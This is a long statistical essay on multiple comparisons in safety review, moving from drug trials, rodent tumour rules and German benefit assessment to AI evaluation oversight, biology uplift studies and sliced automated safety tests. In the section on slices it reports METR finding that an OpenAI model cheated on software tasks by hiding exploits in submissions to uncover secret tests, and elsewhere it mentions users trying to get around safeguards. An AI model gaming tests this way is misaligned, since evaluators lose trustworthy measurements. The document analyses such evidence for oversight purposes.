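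American and European regulators also differ on when companies should report a suspected harm. During a trial, the FDA wants a company to report an unexpected serious event only if the company itself sees evidence that the drug may have caused it. Ball, Kurek and colleagues explain in *Global Regulatory Landscape for Aggregate Safety Assessments* that European regulators want the report if either the company or the treating investigator suspects the drug. The American rule produces fewer useless reports, but it relies on the judgement of the company, which has the most to lose.

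Tiers leave reviewers a lot of freedom. Ball and colleagues, most of whom worked for drug companies, think strict adherence to predefined plans and decision rules is "neither necessary nor practical" in safety monitoring, because nobody can foresee every harm. But when reviewers see the data before choosing which events to examine more closely, they bring back the problem of forking paths. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers flag tier 2 events freely, then treat any flagged event as tier 1 in the next trial.

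### How grouping changes what a panel sees

An event's tier also depends on the term investigators used for it. One may write "nervousness" and another "panic attack", which the standard dictionary treats as separate terms. At the same workshop, FDA staff showed a drug for which anxiety alone stayed below a 2% cut-off. The rate exceeded 2% when they added panic attacks, nervousness and related terms, counting each patient only once.

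The FDA has drawn up 104 such groupings. The narrow version of each includes only terms with a probability above roughly 90% of describing the condition. The broad version lowers that threshold to roughly 30%, so it captures more true cases but also more false positives. Fixing the list beforehand removes one choice that analysts could otherwise make after seeing the data.

Adding trials together can hide a harm too. Soukup gave this example:

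| Trial | Drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 100 (8%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| 2 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| 3 | 75 of 250 (30%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
| Simple total | 93 of 550 (16.9%) | 142 of 800 (17.8%) |

Patients on the drug did worse in all three trials, yet the pooled totals give a relative risk of 0.95, which makes the drug look slightly protective. The third trial had sicker patients and assigned twice as many of them to control as to the drug, which raised the control arm's overall rate of harm. Comparing the arms within each trial and then combining the results gives a relative risk of 1.18, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.49. A panel that receives only the pooled totals can't discover this.

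### The rule for tumours in rodents

Toxicologists have a stricter method. In a standard cancer study of a drug, researchers dose male and female rats and mice for about two years, often with 50 animals of each sex in a group, and pathologists then check dozens of tissues for tumours. These checks are nearly the same in every study, so statisticians could work out in advance how often a harmless drug would fail.

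Joseph Haseman, a statistician at the US National Toxicology Program (NTP), proposed different significance levels for common and rare tumours in 1983. Karl Lin and Mohammad Rahman of the FDA later worked out levels for tests of trend, which ask whether tumours become more frequent as the dose rises. A tumour counts as rare if fewer than 1% of untreated animals develop it. The FDA's rule became:

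| Test | Common tumour | Rare tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Trend across doses | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| One dose group against control | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The significance levels are chosen so that a harmless drug has about a 10% chance of showing a significant increase in at least one type of tumour across both sexes and both species.

It is reasonable to demand less evidence for rare tumours because they hardly ever produce false alarms. If none of 50 control animals has a certain tumour, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least five of 50 dosed animals have it. When the true rate is 1% in every group, fewer than one in 6,000 groups will have five or more animals with the tumour, so the actual error rate is almost zero rather than the nominal 5%.

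For a tumour that a fifth of all animals develop, the real error rate is much closer to the nominal one, so common tumours cause nearly all the false alarms. With 20 independent tests of common tumours, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to 10%.

A Bonferroni correction over every tissue would also require stronger evidence for rare tumours, so it would miss real harms while preventing almost no additional false positives. The FDA's rule instead applies its stricter threshold to common tumours, where most false positives occur. The rule depends on decades of data from untreated rats to show how common each tumour is, and a tumour with a background rate close to 1% could be classed as either rare or common.

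### Mobile-phone radiation and heart tumours in male rats

The NTP ran into this problem when it exposed rats and mice to radiation like that of second- and third-generation mobile phones, for about nine hours a day over two years. It tested two kinds of signal, GSM and CDMA, at three strengths. Some male rats developed malignant schwannomas of the heart, tumours of the cells that sheathe nerves:

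| Signal | No exposure | 1.5 W/kg | 3 W/kg | 6 W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 0 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| CDMA | 0 of 90 (the same rats) | 2 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 6 of 90 |

Female rats showed no significant increase. The NTP doesn't use the FDA's drug rule to reach its conclusions, but the rule is easy to try on these counts. Simple exact tests, which ignore differences in how long the rats lived, give the following p-values:

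| Test | GSM | CDMA | Level if rare | Level if common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 6 W/kg against control | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

All four results are significant if heart schwannoma counts as a rare tumour, but none are significant if it counts as common. The rate in earlier untreated males was about 1%, which is on the border between rare and common.

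The NTP instead grades its findings as clear, some, equivocal or no evidence of cancer-causing activity. Its staff proposed "some evidence" for the heart tumours. In March 2018 a panel of outside experts reviewed the draft and voted eight to three to raise this to "clear evidence". The NTP adopted that rating in its final report that November.

Critics, including the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, objected that the NTP had not allowed for the number of comparisons. The NTP had examined many tissues in two sexes of two species. It had also tested two signals, so even under the FDA's rule the chance of a false alarm would be up to 19% instead of 10%. The two rows of the first table also share one control group, so they don't independently confirm each other. If the true rate is 1%, a group of 90 rats will have no heart schwannomas about 40% of the time, and a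 control group with none by chance would make both signals look harmful.

Ronald Melnick, who led the study's design before he retired from the NTP, and other defenders of the finding replied that a panel shouldn't treat it as one significant p-value among hundreds. The tumours increased with both signals and were most frequent at the highest strength. Some studies of people had already linked heavy phone use to acoustic neuroma, which arises from the same kind of cell. The Ramazzini Institute in Italy, which exposed rats to much weaker radiation of the kind that phone masts emit, also reported heart schwannomas in three of 207 males at its highest strength, compared with none of 412 male controls.

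The counts support the defenders' case against chance more than the critics allowed. At a background rate of 1%, the 540 exposed males should have had about five heart schwannomas, but they had 19. An unusually low tumour count in the control group can't explain that excess, and chance would seldom produce one so large, even if researchers searched hundreds of tissues.

The comparison assumes that earlier control rats are a fair guide, although they lived in different conditions. The exposed males also outlived this study's controls, so they had more time to develop tumours. The NTP adjusted for survival, but no adjustment can fully correct for the controls' early deaths.

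The harm to male rats is thus fairly credible, but whether people are harmed is a separate question. The weakest exposure the rats received was almost 19 times the usual whole-body limit for the public. The FDA, which had asked for the research, disagreed with the phrase "clear evidence" and said the findings should not be applied to human phone use. The panel had voted on what happened in the rats and had no power to order a repeat study or regulate phones.

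### The German dispute over side effects in every subgroup

All these panels choose which harms to examine. In Germany, assessors tried to take that choice away from companies by asking them for nearly everything. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) judges whether a newly approved drug is better than existing treatment, and price negotiations depend heavily on its verdict. An institute called IQWiG assesses the company's dossier for the committee.

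The G-BA explained its demands in G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Verfahrensordnung* (2019). Companies had often reported side effects selectively or incompletely, and had not properly allowed for patients in one arm being treated longer. The new template therefore told them which events to break down by body system and by single diagnosis:

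- any event that at least 10% of patients in one arm had
- any severe or serious event that at least 5% of patients in one arm had
- any event at all that at least ten patients, making up at least 1% of one arm, had

Companies have to report events that the investigators named in advance as being of special interest, whatever their rate. They also have to break results down by sex, age, disease severity, and country or region.

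The health ministry asked in 2018 whether the G-BA could reduce the work without losing critical information. The G-BA held a workshop with the industry, revised its template, and argued that fixed thresholds would give a systematic picture with reasonable effort.

The thresholds can keep a rare but serious harm out of the table. Suppose nine of 1,000 patients on a drug have liver failure and none of 1,000 on control do. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 250 times, but the table would omit the cases because nine is one patient too few. They would be listed separately only if somebody had named liver failure in advance, or if the patients stopped treatment because of it, since the G-BA wants a full list of the reasons for stopping.

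Oddens and colleagues argue that subgroup analyses in German assessments are misleading. They reviewed 422 assessments based on 404 randomised trials. For 140 of these trials, the assessors used only some of the patients, and more than half of the 175 resulting groups contained 50% or less of the trial's original patients. Oddens and colleagues object that dividing these groups further adds both false alarms and missed harms, and that the G-BA publishes the results without warning about either. Their verubecestat exercise was meant to show what companies now have to submit. Subgroup differences appeared in it no more often than expected by chance.

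The industry also complains that much of this work goes unused. vfa's *Only 23% of submitted analyses in pharma companies’ AMNOG dossiers are considered* (2021) reports that IQWiG or the G-BA included 16% of the submitted analyses, excluded 7% with a reason, and did not consider the other 77%. The vfa represents drug companies, which would like shorter dossiers. But if its figures are right, the practice creates a statistical problem as well as wasting time, because an assessor who sees every result and discusses only a few, without saying how they were picked, is reporting selectively, which is what the G-BA wanted to stop.

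Defenders of the German approach can answer that it serves a different purpose from licensing. In slides for an IQWiG meeting, Leverkus (2015) contrasted licensing, where regulators control error rates and concentrate on a main outcome, with benefit assessment, which does neither. The drug is already approved, and the assessor wants to describe all its effects on patients. On this view, a correction for multiplicity would be out of place because the analysis is descriptive. But the G-BA also reaches a verdict that affects the drug's price, so a chance difference in one subgroup could lower what the company is paid.

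The two sides are partly arguing about different demands. The G-BA has good reasons to ask for complete counts, because nobody can check for selective reporting without them. The critics object, with good reason, to attaching a significance test to every count or letting one such test lower a drug's rating. A dossier could include every count and the number of comparisons it allows, with significance tests only for harms named beforehand.

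The G-BA has made some concessions to its critics. BIOPRO, a life-sciences agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg, reports that the committee has eased its requirements on side effects and subgroups for all assessments. In July 2025 the committee also brought its template closer to European guidance, as G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Verfahrensordnung* (2025) explains. Joint European assessments began in January 2025 with new cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapy, and will extend to all centrally approved drugs by 2030. Other countries will then also have to decide how many subgroups to ask for.

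### Who reviews AI evaluation reports

The FDA's reviewers normally receive the records of every patient in a drug's main trials, and the agency can require a company to run a new safety study after approval. No reviewer of AI evaluations has both powers in quite that form. The raw data here are the transcripts of what a model did, the score for each task and, in studies with people, each participant's results. In October 2026 four arrangements exist or are on the way:

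| Reviewer | Access to raw data | Power to require a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators invited by a developer | Full for their own tests; for the developer's tests, whatever it agrees to share | None |
| The EU's AI Office | Reports from developers, and more on request | Can evaluate the model itself |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Depends on how the audits work in practice | Probably none beyond what the developer has promised |
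| Evaluators embedded in a developer | Potentially the fullest, by agreement | None in law |

Invited evaluators include the research group METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. They are more useful than a panel that only reads a report because they usually run their own tests, which can serve as independent data. But the developer decides what they see and for how long, and can refuse a request for the results in every subgroup. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it examine the model's reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication.

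The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models and to have independent evaluators test those models. They may skip independent testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

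The stronger powers come from the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign. The AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code, if the developer's documents are inadequate or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can tell a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

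The AI Office's position resembles PRAC's, except that it could rerun many tests of a model within days, whereas PRAC has to wait years for a company to repeat a trial. The AI Office would still need the developer's original prompts and settings.

Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own published safety rules could find that it skipped a promised retest, but would have nothing to object to if the developer had never promised to follow up on unexpected harms.

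The newest arrangement gives evaluators the most access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see a harm signal while a model is still in development, as a data monitoring committee does during a trial. They could also find out how many analyses staff ran before writing the report.

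A monitoring committee has no legal power over the sponsor either. Its advice carries weight because the trial's charter specifies beforehand which results it will see and whom it will tell, and because a sponsor that ignores it must later explain why to a regulator. The pledges will be worth more if the companies put similar terms in writing: access to every transcript and every slice, the right to publish without approval, and an agreed size of harm signal that triggers a retest before release.

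## Human studies of AI harm

Evaluators inside AI companies would see experiments with people as well as tests of the model alone. Most of these experiments are uplift studies of dangerous tasks. Researchers usually assign access to the AI system at random, so the design resembles a drug trial and the same statistics apply. But the groups are usually small, and participants decide how much to use the system.

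### The GPT-4 study of January 2024

In an early example, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gave 50 biology experts and 50 students five written tasks. In each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Graders who didn't know which participants had used the model scored every answer for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

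With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among experts and 0.25 among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 among experts and 0.41 among students. OpenAI tested each metric on each task in each cohort, applied a Bonferroni correction and found no significant differences. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

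OpenAI does not state how many tests it ran, but five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts give 50. Correcting for that many would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. Each slice of this study had 25 people per arm, as in the earlier example, so a real effect of half a standard deviation had a 55% chance of reaching significance at 0.05 and about a 9% chance at 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

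### One question or fifty

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI's Bonferroni correction was a mistake. He wrote that such corrections guard against searching through many comparisons for a significant result. In his view, OpenAI's study needed no correction because it had one obvious question, whether people are more accurate with the model than without it. He said the correction made a real risk look insignificant, the opposite of p-hacking, though he thought OpenAI had probably done this by accident.

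Marcus is right that the analysis was badly suited to the question, and splitting the data by task weakened it as much as the correction did. Suppose GPT-4 improves scores on every task by half a standard deviation, and people's scores on different tasks correlate at 0.2. Averaging each person's five scores cancels much of the noise, so the same improvement is 0.83 standard deviations of the average. Testing that average once at the 0.05 threshold has about 90% power. Testing the tasks separately at 0.001 has about 9% power for each, and less than a 40% chance of finding an improvement in accuracy on at least one of the five.

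It is less clear that total accuracy was the one obvious test. OpenAI's report mentions no registered plan that put it first, and OpenAI had already seen the results when it wrote the footnote describing what that test would have shown. If completeness had been significant instead, someone could have called that the obvious test. A cautious reader might therefore count ten tests, one for each of five total scores in two cohorts, and use a threshold of 0.005.

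OpenAI didn't report the p-value for total accuracy, as Marcus also complained, so readers can't tell whether the result passes that threshold. A "significant" result could have a p-value of 0.04, which would fail a correction for the two cohorts alone, or 0.002, which would survive a correction for all ten tests. A reviewer could have settled most of this dispute by asking for the p-value. OpenAI also doesn't make clear whether the footnote refers to experts, students or everyone.

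### Testing the critic's slices

Marcus then looked for harm in smaller subsets of the data, where his findings are weaker than the one he defended. OpenAI had treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 on a task as a rough sign of worrying ability, and counted the people who reached it. On each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached that score. Marcus compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, which happens one time in 32.

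The coin comparison fails because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 arm happened to include more capable people, it would tend to do better on every task. Even if the model were useless, that arm would lead on all five tasks about 8% of the time if scores on different tasks correlate at 0.2, and one time in six if they correlate at 0.5. Marcus could also have pointed to a lead on all five tasks among the students if there had been one, which further raises the chance of finding such a pattern by luck.

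He singled out one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score, compared with one of 25 without it, and wrote that experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which works directly with small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17. That is before allowing for the choice of this task out of five. If each of five independent tasks had a 17% chance of looking this lopsided, at least one would do so about 60% of the time. (OpenAI used Barnard's test, which is usually a little more sensitive than Fisher's, and found nothing significant either.)

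Marcus also concluded that GPT-4 helps experts more than students. The gains differ by 0.63 points, but OpenAI reports no test of that difference. If the experts' gain was 2.5 standard errors above zero and the students' scores were equally noisy, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.2. Even a real difference might not be due to expertise, because the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

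His recommendation to repeat the study with more experts and a single preregistered test is still a sensible response to a signal of this strength.

### "At most" a mild uplift

OpenAI said that GPT-4 may improve experts' access to information about biological threats, and did not claim to have shown that the model was safe. It warned that common statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, and that false negatives could be much worse in a test meant to give early warning.

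But OpenAI's summary also said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", and a claim about an effect's maximum size needs a confidence interval. If the footnote refers to experts alone, significance at 0.05 requires a standard error below about 0.52 points, and the 95% interval could then reach 1.9 points. Readers can't tell whether 1.9 points out of 10 would be mild. OpenAI said that nobody yet knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so it had no margin for an equivalence test.

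### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written answers show what people can find out, which may differ from what they can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical ability. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five practical tasks without a teacher. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers switched off.

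The main endpoint was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also reported several other analyses, which differ in how much a reviewer should trust them:

| Analysis | Status | With AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, main endpoint | 5.2% and 6.6%, p = 0.76 |
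| Cell culture, everyone | Planned, secondary | 68.8% and 55.3%, p = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | Planned, supporting | 79.7% and 62.5%, p = 0.025 |
| Time to succeed at cell culture | Planned, exploratory | About six days sooner, p = 0.02 |
| Steps reached within each task | Exploratory | 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task |
| Success at a typical task | Post hoc | 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |

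Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started work. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. That plan replaced their original test with Fisher's exact test because so few participants were succeeding. After the trial, they also lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level.

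Blinding protects the comparison here, although changes like these usually suggest forking paths. An analyst who can't see which arm a participant is in can't choose the test or pass mark that makes AI look dangerous or harmless. The p-values for the planned analyses therefore remain valid, even though the data influenced some of the choices.

### What the endpoint and the pooled model support

The main result provides little evidence about small or moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, which would have given the trial 90% power, but only nine people finished. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

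The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction and a doubling, but not with the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. By that standard, the trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a dangerous advantage. It would not satisfy a regulator worried about a single success, because the interval for the absolute difference reaches almost seven more people finishing out of every 100.

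The pooled model was meant to get more information from the same participants. The endpoint counts nine successes, while the model uses every participant's results on all five tasks. It accounts for each task's difficulty and each person's skill, and pulls the five task estimates towards one another, as shrinkage does for slices. For the three core tasks combined, it gives a relative risk of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, much narrower than the endpoint's.

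The 1.42 estimates something slightly different, which is how much AI would help new people with a new task of the same kind. Its interval is a credible interval, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside it if the model's assumptions are right. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, which is roughly as strong as a one-sided p-value of 0.15. The published interval also implies a probability of about 13% that AI at least doubles success. This second figure is more useful to a safety reviewer, because the 85.5% includes improvements as small as 5% as well as doublings.

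Hong and colleagues chose one of four candidate models after the trial by checking how well each predicted held-out results. The four gave similar pooled estimates, so this choice probably matters little. The assumption that the five tasks are a fair sample of the work involved is more doubtful. Most participants passed two of them, and those two provide roughly half of the information. On one of the harder tasks, the AI group did slightly worse than the other group. Help with the easy steps may not carry over to the difficult ones, and the model can't show that it does.

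The two results are therefore compatible. The endpoint rules out very large effects on finishing the core tasks, and under the pooled model, a small benefit is somewhat more likely than not. Neither result applies to the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since models and their users are both improving.

If AI really raises the share of people who finish from 6.6% to 9.4%, a factor of 1.42, a confirmatory trial with the same endpoint would need about 1,200 people per arm to detect the effect with 80% power, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. Detecting a gap as large as the one in cell culture would take only about 155 per arm. That gap is probably inflated because it was the largest among the core tasks, and cell culture is less relevant to danger than the whole sequence. But so few people finish the whole sequence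 that a trial using it as the endpoint would be likely to miss a moderate harm unless the trial were very large.

### Cell culture and the regular attenders

The cell culture result is the closest the trial comes to a harm signal confined to one task. In their discussion, Hong and colleagues state that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance", which is a stronger claim than the planned test supports. They did not correct for testing four secondary tasks because, they argue, each measures a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither p-value (0.059 or 0.025) meets it.

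The lower of those p-values comes from a per-protocol analysis, which included only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished all five tasks. It excluded 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, and two of the people excluded from each group had succeeded at cell culture. The AI group therefore still had 11 more successes than the internet group, the same difference as among all participants. The p-value fell because the exclusions removed 21 people who had failed.

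People may give up because the AI didn't help them or because they had no AI. Almost equal numbers left each arm, which is reassuring, but the people who left one arm could still differ from those who left the other. The analysis of all participants deserves more weight because it keeps the random assignment intact.

The AI group's faster success in cell culture and greater progress through individual steps both support a real benefit, but they aren't separate confirmations of it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. However, anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three, so the step results are even less independent of each other than the results of Marcus's five tasks.

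Hong and colleagues also looked at whether AI helped some people more than others with cell culture. In the internet group, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were significantly more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.02). In the AI group, the association was not significant (1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost identical and the interaction test gives p = 0.90, so the difference in significance does not show that AI makes up for weaker reasoning.

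None of the other interactions was significant, but this is weak reassurance because the intervals are wide. For each standard deviation of earlier experience with AI, the benefit could have shrunk by as much as 72% or grown by as much as 16%.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a far larger effect. Novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Across eight sets of tasks, those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four sets that both groups attempted.

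Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the estimate is almost six standard errors above no effect and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The average improvement is given as 4.16, yet Zhang and colleagues report that the largest improvement on any single set was about fourfold, and an average should not exceed the maximum. The 4.16 may therefore be an odds ratio. If so, a novice who got 20% of answers right without AI would get about 51% right with it, or two and a half times as many.

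The design has weaknesses that no correction for multiplicity would fix. Ten people without a scientific background did six of the eight problem sets, the multiple-choice and written ones, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating cancels out lasting differences in ability, since each person serves as their own control, but it doesn't show how much the benefit varies between people, and ten is a small sample of novices. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical training and could program. Each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

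Participants also knew when they had AI, because no placebo for a chatbot exists. Those who expected it to help may have tried harder with it or given up sooner without it. This could exaggerate a difference, although it seems unlikely to produce one this large. A few participants found some of the questions online, in two sets that other researchers had published in full. Zhang and colleagues stopped using one of those sets early.

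A more important limit is what the tasks measured. Zhang and colleagues found that novices can answer far more questions with AI, but Hong and colleagues found that AI improved novices' performance on hands-on tasks modestly at most. The two teams tested overlapping generations of models, so improvements in AI explain little of the gap. A company that reported only the question-answering study would overstate the danger from novices. Neither study tested people who already have laboratory skills, so a company that reported only the hands-on study could miss any help the same models give them.

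### Loneliness and heavy use

Uplift studies look for harm that a user might do to others. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial of whether a chatbot can harm its user. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

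MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This was the finding that attracted attention, and it came from a non-randomised comparison. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes a small number of people who used the chatbot far more than the trial required and were more likely to report lower well-being than at the start.

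People become heavy users only after a study begins, so a link between heavy use and loneliness may simply mean that lonely people chatted more. Comparing people with their own starting point removes differences that were already there, but it doesn't help if someone's life got worse in the second week and they turned to the chatbot in the third. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily causes harm.

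Preregistration would make the p-value valid, but the result would still be an association between loneliness and a choice that the participants made themselves.

OpenAI's paper shows how misleading it can be to compare groups that users chose for themselves. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, people who used voice were more likely to have emotional conversations than people who typed. In the trial, where the researchers decided who would use voice, they found no clear evidence of that difference. The likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. A reviewer who had only the records of ordinary use could have blamed the voice feature for the difference.

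A subtler problem with the trial's comparison of voice and text is that the researchers controlled for how long each person used the chatbot, which the assigned mode may itself have changed. With that control, people in both voice groups tended to finish with better well-being than people who typed. Suppose voice improves well-being by one point among people who chat for the same length of time, but also leads people to chat for longer, which lowers their well-being by two points. Voice then lowers well-being by one point overall, but an analysis that controls for time shows a one-point benefit. Comparing everybody assigned to voice with everybody assigned to text, however long they chatted, avoids this problem because it preserves the random assignment.

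Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so even that comparison can show only whether one form of chatbot is worse than another, not whether people would be better off without one.

The same problem affects studies of dangerous skills. In Hong and colleagues' trial, individuals' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An analysis that was not in the trial's plan found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between dose and effect. But the odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong relationship is also possible. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

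To find out what heavy use does, researchers have to randomise something that changes it. They could give half of the participants a daily time limit and compare everyone in the two groups, including those who ignore the limit. If the limit affects loneliness only by changing the time people spend chatting, then:

effect of one extra minute a day = difference in average loneliness / difference in average daily minutes

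Suppose the limit reduces average use from 25 minutes a day to 15, and average loneliness falls by 0.1 points. Each daily minute of use then adds about 0.01 points of loneliness. This assumes the limit affects loneliness only by changing use, which could be false if people resent the limit and feel worse because of it. The estimate also applies only to people whose use the limit changes, and the heaviest users may be the most likely to ignore it. For uplift studies, Hong and colleagues suggest more training in how to use AI. If researchers gave a random half of the AI group that training, they could learn whether skilled use is more dangerous than the use they observed.

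## Slices of automated AI evaluations

Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to test one kind of harm, but most safety evaluations of AI models involve no participants. A program sends the model thousands of prompts, another program (often a second AI model) grades each answer as safe or harmful, and the developer publishes the results by category, such as self-harm, fraud or weapons. Each category is a slice, and a report with 40 slices can produce false alarms just as a drug trial with 40 subgroups can. However, some conclusions from a bad slice don't depend on how many slices anyone searched.

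### Three claims from one slice

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Effect of searching many slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can write working malware | One verified transcript | None |
| Rate | The model answers 9% of self-harm prompts harmfully | A fair sample of prompts | Exaggerates the rate in the worst slice |
| Comparison | The new model does this more often than the old one | Both models tested under the same conditions | Produces differences by chance |

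Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, treat drawing claims from findings as a form of rigour separate from using correct methods. Researchers can run a correct test and still make a claim that its results don't support.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks and found that it cheated. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. One genuine transcript of this shows that the model can do it, however many transcripts METR read. That claim doesn't need a p-value because it isn't about how often the model does it.

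Someone still has to verify the transcript by checking that the malware runs and that the answer came from the model under test. This check matters more in a long search, because a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 will flag about ten in a run of 10,000 even if the model never does anything harmful.

A measured failure rate depends on which prompts the developer chose. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a prompt, a 9% failure rate on those prompts adds only nine harmful answers per 100,000 conversations.

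Claims that compare two models avoid this problem if both get the same prompts, but the reviewer should check that the older model was tested again. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Both models also need the same computing budget. Vaccaro points out that allowing an AI agent more tokens, turns or tool calls can change its strategy as well as its score.

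### When the worst attempt is the right measure

A reviewer should sometimes want the worst result over many attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts, just as the family-wise error rate grows with the number of tests, but here each success is a real harm instead of a false alarm. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

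The worst result across repeated attempts is the right measure if attackers can retry easily, need only one success and can recognise it. Someone attacking a computer system usually meets all three conditions, since they can see whether they got in. A novice asking for a dangerous recipe may not meet the third, because they can't tell one correct answer from 999 wrong ones. For a person in a crisis who asks a chatbot for help once, the failure rate matters more than the worst result.

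The number of attempts has to match what an attacker could make. If 1,000 attempts produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and an attacker making 10,000 attempts could expect 30 successes. Comparing two models by their worst result also requires equal numbers of attempts. If both models fail 0.1% of the time, one tested 5,000 times will almost certainly fail at least once, while one tested 100 times has a less than 10% chance of failing.

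### What differs from a trial

Retesting is easy, so a developer has little excuse for leaving a signal untested, but can also keep retesting until the signal disappears. If a retest has an 89% chance of detecting a real harm, the chance that at least one of three retests misses it is about 30%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many retests the developer ran.

Prompts are often less independent than patients. Developers commonly write a template and fill in different names or places, so a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, the sample is worth fewer independent prompts by a factor of:

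1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If 100 prompts come evenly from ten templates and the correlation between results within a template (ρ) is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the slice provides about as much information as 27 independent prompts. Running the same 100 prompts again adds little information.

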